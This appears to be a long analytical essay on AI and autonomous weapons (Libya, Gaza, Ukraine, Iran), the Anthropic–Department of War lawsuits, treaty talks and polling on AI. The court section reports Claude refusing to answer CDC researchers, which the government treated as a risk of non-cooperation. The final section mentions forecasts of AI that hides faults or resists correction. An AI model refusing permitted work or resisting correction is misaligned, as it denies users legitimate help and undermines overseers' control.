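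A year later, a UN Panel of Experts described the retreat in a 548-page report on the war. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage that made the drone famous. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

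The passage does not establish which of these weapons hit whom, or whether any Kargu-2 attacked while disconnected. A drone that can work without a data link does not necessarily choose its own target, because an operator may have marked a vehicle on a screen before the link dropped. The panel called the weapons "fire, forget and find", which suggests that they could search for targets, but the phrase describes a capability rather than a particular strike.

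The panel also did not write that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but these were almost certainly missile systems, not Haftar's troops, as the technology site The Verge took them to be. The phrase comes directly after a reference to Pantsir S-1 anti-aircraft missile systems, and the same sentence goes on to describe using those systems in a way that avoided jamming.

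News outlets noticed the passage in the spring of 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. Further down, the article added "if confirmed" and acknowledged that nobody knew whether any soldiers had died. It also quoted the panel as writing that a Kargu-2 may have "hunted down and ... engaged" the soldiers. It left out the word "remotely" and the uncrewed aircraft that the panel had listed as the other possible attackers.

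STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the magazine Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company's advertising had promised on-board machine-learning software that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities in its advertising and a diplomatic reason to play them down afterwards. Both statements could still be true, since a drone may be able to recognise a person but need an operator's command to attack.

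Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" an autonomous attack using machine learning. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had also been used in the battle.

The Harpy had been finding and attacking radars by itself for decades, so what was new in a confirmed case would have been how the weapon recognised its target. Kallenborn noted that a child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

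### Why outsiders cannot see who chose the target

If a drone hits a truck, the wreckage and a bystander's video would look the same whether the operator steered the drone all the way, picked the truck and let the software finish the approach, or sent the drone to search an area for trucks. Rešlová quotes Kallenborn as saying that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

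Footage from the drone itself is only slightly better evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. Software often draws a box around each object it recognises, whether or not a person then selects one, so a box around a truck does not show who or what chose it. A captured drone may reveal which software it carries, but not necessarily which functions were on during an attack, because an army can switch them on and off for each mission.

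The best evidence would be the drone's log and a record of the operator's commands. The explosion usually destroys the log, and the army that launched the drone keeps the record of commands. Investigators had comparable recordings for Iran Air Flight 655, but nobody outside the Turkish or Libyan forces has had any for the Kargu-2.

This also makes a ban on autonomous weapons hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone is autonomous may depend only on a software setting, which its owner could change after the inspector leaves.

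### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023 is better documented, though much of the detail comes from anonymous sources. The army has openly described one system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day.

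Lavender, by contrast, marked people as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, relying on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

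The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender correct about 90% of the time, and that the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining why it had selected each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no female fighters.

If the 10% error rate and the 20-second review time held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and one person could have reviewed every name in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking the person's sex would have caught few of the mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong and 10 of those 100 were women, the check would remove the 10 women and leave 90 errors among 990 names, raising the share of correctly marked names from 90% to 91%. According to the officers, the men wrongly marked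 included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone. A reviewer would have needed to look at the underlying intelligence to find them.

The 90% figure is uncertain because the army's own analysts decided which answers were right, and it was unclear who counted as a Hamas operative. One source said the developers had trained the system partly on employees of Gaza's interior security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Another said the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold. People chose both the proxy and the threshold, as they did with COMPAS.

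Much of the reported harm also came from decisions made by people. The officers said commanders had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant, and that the army often bombed such men at home at night. Under those rules, an attack on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family. Similarly, in the Dutch benefits affair, a risk model selected people, but officials had already decided how severely to treat those selected.

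The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful. The directives may well have required this, but they do not show what officers did during the busiest weeks.

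*The Guardian* then found a recording that weakens part of the denial. At a conference in Tel Aviv in February 2023, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, had described how his team used machine learning to find the other members of a group from the known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. The recording supports the claim that the army had such a tool, but not the claims about the 20 seconds or the error rate. Those depend on the six officers, who had first-hand knowledge but may have seen only part of the system. No court or independent inquiry has tested their accounts.

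Even if every reported detail is accurate, Lavender was a targeting support system, not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved each name and a pilot dropped an ordinary bomb. Most definitions of autonomous weapons don't specify how long the officer must think or what he must know. An officer who approves three names a minute may have no more influence on the result than a Patriot crew that trusted its display, but legally the decision is still his.

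### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack themselves

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals, and a small drone controlled by video often loses its link in the last few hundred metres, as it drops behind trees or buildings. Developers responded with what soldiers call last-mile guidance. The operator flies the drone towards the front and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then compares each new camera frame with the previous one to find the marked patch of the image again, and steers to keep it in the centre, so the drone continues towards the vehicle even if the link fails.

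Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, calls these drones semi-autonomous. That fits the American directive, since the operator picks the vehicle. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, or correct the software if smoke hides the vehicle and the tracker locks on to another one.

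The military advantage seems large. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone's chance is independent, an operator needs an average of five to ten drones for one hit at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher rates. The figures measure only whether a drone reaches the target the operator marked, not whether the operator marked the right target.

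The evidence is weaker for drones that search for targets by themselves. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that soldiers had used it on a small scale to attack without an operator. Like STM's denial, this claim came from the manufacturer. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets using an onboard computer. Captured hardware is good evidence of what a drone can do, but it cannot alone show how often Russia used the function, and Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as lawless.

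The most careful public statements are consistent with limited use of autonomous weapons. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that activists believe drones able to strike independently have appeared "in some instances" but not on a wide scale. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one, while manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike. Jamming gives both armies a reason to hand that decision to the drones, because it can cut the link that a drone needs when a person controls its strikes.

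### AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to help plan its attacks on Iran in 2026, and this time the military acknowledged it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the official assurance that humans make the final decisions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports, citing *The Washington Post*, that a chatbot made by Anthropic helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

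A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how much attention each target received. Many officers can work in parallel, and fifty teams would have had an average of 72 minutes for each target. Planners also normally study fixed sites such as air bases and missile stores long before a war. To judge how carefully the targets were reviewed, we would need to know how many people reviewed the proposals, how many they rejected, and what information they had apart from the software's output. The American military has published none of this, nor an error rate.

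Antena 3 also states that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with very many casualties. The figure covers strikes in which software did anything from sorting intelligence about a target to proposing the target itself. It does not show how many people died because of a computer's mistake rather than a human mistake or a deliberate decision to accept civilian deaths.

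### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The refusal led to two lawsuits, and the court papers contain unusually detailed accounts of both sides' positions. The department appears in them as the Department of War, the name it has used since September 2025.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), military users could do more with Claude than ordinary customers, including analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but they could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no way to see what the defence department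 asked Claude to do or to block a forbidden use by technical means. The limits did not rule out using Claude to propose targets for people to approve, so its reported use in Iran appears to have been compatible with them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the limits were based on what the company knew about "these particular models" and how they fail. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

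Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The principle is reasonable, because elected governments answer for how they fight, and a commander who needs a supplier's permission might not get it in time. The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By that account, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned weapon.

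Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The company refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum and later expanded on them in testimony.

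| The department's argument | What the California court found in the record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it |
| Claude could degrade as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model does not change, and the department tests each replacement |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | It sought no restriction beyond its usage policy. Michael said it had offered exceptions if the department telephoned for permission |
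| An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation | Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection |

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth had relied on concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

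Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the second law required bad intentions, because it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate in an operation and cost lives. The majority cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency, and evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. It also rejected the constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the second law as requiring malice too.

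Lin and the appeals court viewed some of the same evidence very differently. The refusals had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The appeals court found the refusals a reasonable cause for concern and deferred to Hegseth on how much risk to accept in wartime.

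Both sides argued that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic thought it too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and the government thought it might refuse to help at a critical moment. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Replacing it with a competitor's model would remove Anthropic's restrictions without making the system more predictable.

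The designation under the second law remains in force. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the Pentagon had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by 30 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

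### The treaty talks to November 2026

While the Pentagon was arguing in court that an unpredictable model was a security risk, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a rule that autonomous weapons must be predictable. These positions conflict less than they appear to, since a government may want to judge reliability for itself without being bound by a treaty standard.

The talks under the Convention on Conventional Weapons had moved slowly. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, governments agreed only to "intensify" their work, which ICRC (2021) called a missed opportunity. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. To reach agreement, it dropped a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, which IANS attributes to pressure from the United States and Russia. That requirement might have covered systems like Lavender,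 which a rule limited to autonomous weapons would miss.

In October, 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on binding rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against. Nine countries abstained, including China. The vote did not bind the Geneva talks, where each of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

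The next review conference opened there on 16 November. Russia immediately held up the agenda by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the main proposal through the week. He writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account of the wording matches what the conference president told reporters.

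| Time | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
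| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and delegates said its diplomats had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The final text gives an expert group two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

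Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats cited by Antena 3 accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had sought a compromise. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Some governments considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, as Schmitt had argued in 2013.

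The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target human beings. It would allow others, with limits on where, for how long and against what armies may use them. In 2021 it said these limits matched how armies then used such weapons, which was mostly against objects and away from civilians. That claim made the proposal look easy to accept, but it becomes less true as drones improve.

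These rules would cover only some of the weapons used since 2020. A Kargu-2 that searched for people by itself would be illegal. A Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked would probably remain legal, and so would an air-defence battery that shoots at missiles. Neither ban would apply to Lavender, because an officer approved each name.

Stop Killer Robots likewise seeks a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Before the conference, the coalition, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had asked for a treaty within one year. Afterwards, the coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

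Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. No single country could then veto the text. But Russia and the United States never joined the cluster-munitions treaty, and both could also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

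## What the cases did to public opinion

Pollsters can test whether an event changed public opinion by asking similar people the same question before and after it. Polls about self-driving cars come close to this. Polls about autonomous weapons began years before anyone reported an attack by such a weapon, so the opposition they found must have had other causes. The main American survey about biased software came two years after ProPublica's article on COMPAS, too late to measure the article's effect.

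### Fear of self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Poll | Afraid to ride | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | Old |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Old |
| December 2017 | 63% | Old |
| April 2018 | 73% | Old |
| January 2019 | 71% | Old |
| 2021 | 54% | New |
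| 2022 | 55% | New |
| 2023 | 68% | New |
| 2024 | 66% | New |
| 2025 | 61% | New |

In 2016, Automotive Fleet reported that 75% of U.S. drivers feared self-driving cars (*75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*). Fear seemed to be easing by the end of 2017, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). After Elaine Herzberg and Walter Huang died in March 2018, the next poll found that the share of drivers who were afraid had risen by ten percentage points. The increase was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). Nearly two-thirds of adults also said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

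Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) gives a margin of error of four points for that year's poll. If the other polls were about as precise, the margin for a difference between two polls is just under six points, which is smaller than the rise. The rise also lasted at least until January 2019.

AAA attributed the rise in fear to the crashes, and the timing supports that. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and the polls do not show why. December's figure was the lowest under the old method. If something unrelated had made it unusually low, part of the rise would have happened without the crashes. Even after the crashes, fear was no higher than in early 2017, so they may have reversed a recent decline more than they created new fear.

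Joshua Brown's death in 2016 had no visible effect, since the change from 75% to 78% is within the margin of error. Brown was using a driver-assistance feature in his own car, whereas Herzberg was a pedestrian who had no part in the test that killed her. That difference might explain the stronger reaction to her death, but so might the amount of news coverage, and AAA's question cannot separate the two.

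AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) says its results are "not directly comparable" with earlier ones because the poll moved from telephone to mostly online. Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021) reports that 54% of drivers were afraid in 2021, but the share who were unsure had risen from 7% in April 2018 to 28% in 2020 and 32% in 2021. Much of the apparent drop in fear since 2019 could therefore be due to more people choosing "unsure" when polled online.

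Under the new method, the largest increase in fear was the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023, reported in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. That rise came before a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The first poll after that crash found slightly less fear, and by January 2025 the share of respondents who were afraid had fallen to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). A yearly poll can miss a brief reaction, but these results don't support the idea that every notorious crash leaves the public more afraid.

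### Trust in the wrong kind of car

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a separate survey that asked about each level of automation. It covers about 2,000 people a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels. The analysis included only licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about the levels.

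Trust in Level 2 systems, which include Tesla's Autopilot, rose between 2019 and 2025, but trust in Levels 4 and 5, which need no human supervision, fell. Comfort with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars also fell, while comfort with fully automated trains increased. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

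These trends do not match the safety record, which in the same years included several fatal Autopilot crashes and low injury rates for Waymo. Drivers may prefer a car they can take over, though the Autopilot crashes suggest that this reassurance is partly misplaced. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses damaged trust in full automation. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about what news people had seen.

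The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers more than once, which gives better evidence of people changing their minds than comparing two separate samples. Of those who had preferred a Level 4 or Level 5 car in 2019 or 2020, 57% chose a lower level in 2024 or 2025. Half of those who had wanted Level 0 or 1 chose a higher one. Slightly inconsistent answers would produce some of this movement towards the middle, because someone who starts at the top of a scale can only move down. The group was also not representative of the country.

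People who have ridden in a driverless car tend to fear them much less. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable in one. Among people who had taken a ride, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people who fear driverless cars seldom ride in them, so this gap doesn't by itself show that riding reduces fear. Cox Automotive, a car-services company, asked riders directly whether their opinion had changed, and 83% said it had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence that rides reassure people, although it relies on riders' memory of their earlier opinions and covers only people willing to try.

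The two surveys differ on how many people that is. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* gives Cox's figure as 18%, which is more than three times the Pew Research Center's. Robotaxi services grew between February and October, but probably not by enough to explain the difference, so the samples or the questions must also have differed. Cox published its results a month before California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

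Some of the unease about driverless vehicles is economic, and even a perfect safety record would not remove it. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 adults' answers to an earlier Pew survey. About 85% expected driverless vehicles to lead to job losses, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect these economic harms.

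### Opposition to autonomous weapons

The market research company Ipsos has asked adults in more than 20 countries the same question about autonomous weapons three times. The results are averages across countries.

| | January 2017 | Late 2018 | November 2020 to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Not opposed | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Unsure | 19% | 17% | 17% |

Campaigners paid for the later two polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) states that Human Rights Watch commissioned the 2018 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign also commissioned the next poll. Human Rights Watch's summary gives opposition in that poll as 62%. The question is fairly neutral. It explains how the weapons would differ from current drones and asks how people feel about their use in war. But it opens by mentioning that the United Nations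 is reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications", which may have made some people wary.

The increase came between the first two polls, when "Slaughterbots" was released and Google employees protested against Project Maven. Nobody can tell whether either contributed, because Ipsos did not ask whether people had heard of them, and it added countries over time. Opinion also varied widely by country. In the last survey, 76% of Swedes were opposed and 56% of Indians were in favour, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The Indian sample was richer and more urban than the country as a whole.

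Ipsos let opponents choose more than one reason. Two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, but only 42% chose technical failure, the one reason that a case like the Patriot shootdowns would directly support. The last interviews also took place two months before the United Nations report on Libya made the Kargu-2 drone famous. Most of this opposition therefore seems to rest on principle and imagination, as the campaign's own arguments did, rather than on any known attack.

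### How far the wording moves opinion

Campaigners had a legal reason to care about these numbers. The Martens Clause in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. They argued that autonomous weapons might be unlawful, even without a treaty banning them, if the public found them repugnant.

In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and why. Most opposed them, including most of the military personnel. Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the question needed context. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he described different military situations to different groups of people. Support was 61% when the weapons protected American troops and worked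 better than the alternatives, but 41% when they were for attack and worked no better, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such surveys.

When Horowitz described no scenario, 48% of respondents were opposed and 38% were in favour. This is close to the result for the unfavourable scenario, so people who hear nothing about military benefits may assume there are none.

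Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that every scenario gave people a reason to approve. None mentioned weapons that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compared the method to asking people about torture after telling them that it works and that a bomb is about to explode. In her view, conscience is what holds people back when they have practical reasons to act, so questions that offer such reasons measure something else.

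Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Her survey had already established that opposition existed, so he had tested whether it would survive favourable information. He argued that most people know little about the subject, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion, and that politicians would supply this kind of context in a real debate. He also acknowledged that his sample was not representative and that unfavourable scenarios would probably have increased opposition.

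Carpenter's question gives a fair picture of public opinion when no one is trying to change it, and Horowitz's experiment shows that a government could shift that opinion, at least for the few minutes an online survey takes. Neither shows what people would think after hearing both sides for months. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues partly filled the gap that Carpenter had identified with a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They found that information about targeting risks influenced support in similar ways in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

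*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI in January 2026. Support was lower for lethal uses and for uses that left more to the software. A system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions mostly opposed that system, but their objection had little bearing on their views of the other uses, including software that identifies targets for air strikes.

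The public objects most strongly to weapons that act alone, although there is the least evidence that these have been used. People are more accepting of systems that require human approval, such as Lavender, in which an officer approves each name. These systems have figured in far more reported deaths than weapons acting alone.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society in general, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Contrary to their expectation, people who saw AI as riskier were somewhat more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. If so, publicity about the risks could increase support for military AI, the opposite of what campaigners want.

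### Physical danger and biased scores

Before most of the research on biased software appeared, people in Britain worried more about machines that could hurt them. In a study published in 2017 by the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, participants saw self-driving cars and household robots as riskier than software for predicting crime or diagnosing disease. They cited the chance of physical harm, according to Rodriguez in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*.

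The examples may have influenced the ranking. Julia Powles, a researcher then at Cornell, pointed out that the participants had heard about an unusually impressive study of breast cancer diagnosis, which left them confident that the software would not make mistakes. But the fear of physical harm also makes sense, because anyone can picture a car hitting a pedestrian, whereas an unfair score is hard to notice even for the person it harms.

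In mid-2018, the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about specific scoring systems. It found that 56% considered it unacceptable to use a risk score in parole decisions, and 57% objected to software that screens résumés. More objected to software that analyses video of job interviews (67%) and to a personal finance score built from many kinds of consumer data (68%). Asked about computer programs in general, 58% thought they would always reflect some human bias, while 40% thought designers could make them free of it.

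These answers resemble the conclusions of ProPublica and Buolamwini, but the respondents may not have read about either. About half of those surveyed thought a parole score would be fair, so some must have considered it both fair and unacceptable. When opponents gave reasons, they mentioned possible bias less often than the objection that people are complicated and can change, which applies equally to accurate and biased scores.

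Concern about bias does not always turn people against software. In a Pew survey of December 2022, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, but 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants alike, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many who consider human recruiters biased hope a program would be fairer, which was also the argument for Amsterdam's welfare model.

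No survey of this kind can show how the COMPAS case affected public opinion, because nobody had asked the same questions before May 2016. A better design would interview the same people repeatedly, or compare people interviewed just before a story broke with others interviewed just after. Few pollsters measured attitudes to risk scores often enough to do either.

### Who gets the blame

Experiments can test the narrower question of whether how a story is written changes readers' answers. If researchers randomly assign people to read different versions, any consistent difference between the groups' answers comes from the differences between the versions.

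Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), used this method with hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

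Real crashes usually involve both kinds of error. After the Tempe crash the courts convicted only the operator, and the Miami jury in the Benavides case put most of the responsibility on the Tesla's driver. Two cases prove little, since prosecutors and jurors had evidence and legal rules that the study's participants did not. Awad and colleagues concluded from their study that if juries tend to blame the machine too little, lawsuits alone may not put enough pressure on manufacturers, and safety may need rules set in advance.

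A similar pattern appears with bias. Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), described companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company liable, when an algorithm had made the decisions. They saw no prejudiced motive in a program. An employer that uses software to make decisions may therefore face less anger, even when the harm to applicants is the same.

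### The dispute over present and distant risks

Researchers drew different lessons from the early cases. In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's article, Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from discrimination that software was already causing. The same month, Dario Amodei and colleagues described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* how a system given a slightly wrong goal could do harm while working as instructed. They thought researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, but expected the problem to matter more as systems became more capable.

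The disagreement became much more vocal in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that the harm came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination, and that talk of powerful future minds distracted from the people responsible.

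The case for focusing on present harms is strongest where the fault lay in an organisation's choices. Dutch families lost a year's childcare benefit because of how officials applied the law, and no advance in controlling intelligent machines would have helped them. Present harms also have victims who can testify and error rates that auditors can measure, so people can check whether a remedy works, which they cannot do with forecasts of catastrophe.

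Others see the early cases as small instances of the larger problem. In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the writer Brian Christian treats COMPAS and the fear of uncontrollable AI as parts of one subject, the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want. The hospital software that accurately predicted spending instead of illness fits this description. A more capable system with a poorly chosen goal would pursue it more effectively, and people might have nothing like the blood tests to check its output against.

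The resemblance is limited. The hospital could change its software's target once researchers had found the mistake, and the software did nothing to prevent the change. The most serious forecasts involve systems that would hide their faults or resist correction, and a biased score is not evidence that such systems will exist. Someone can accept all of the bias researchers' findings and still think catastrophe unlikely, or think it likely for other reasons.

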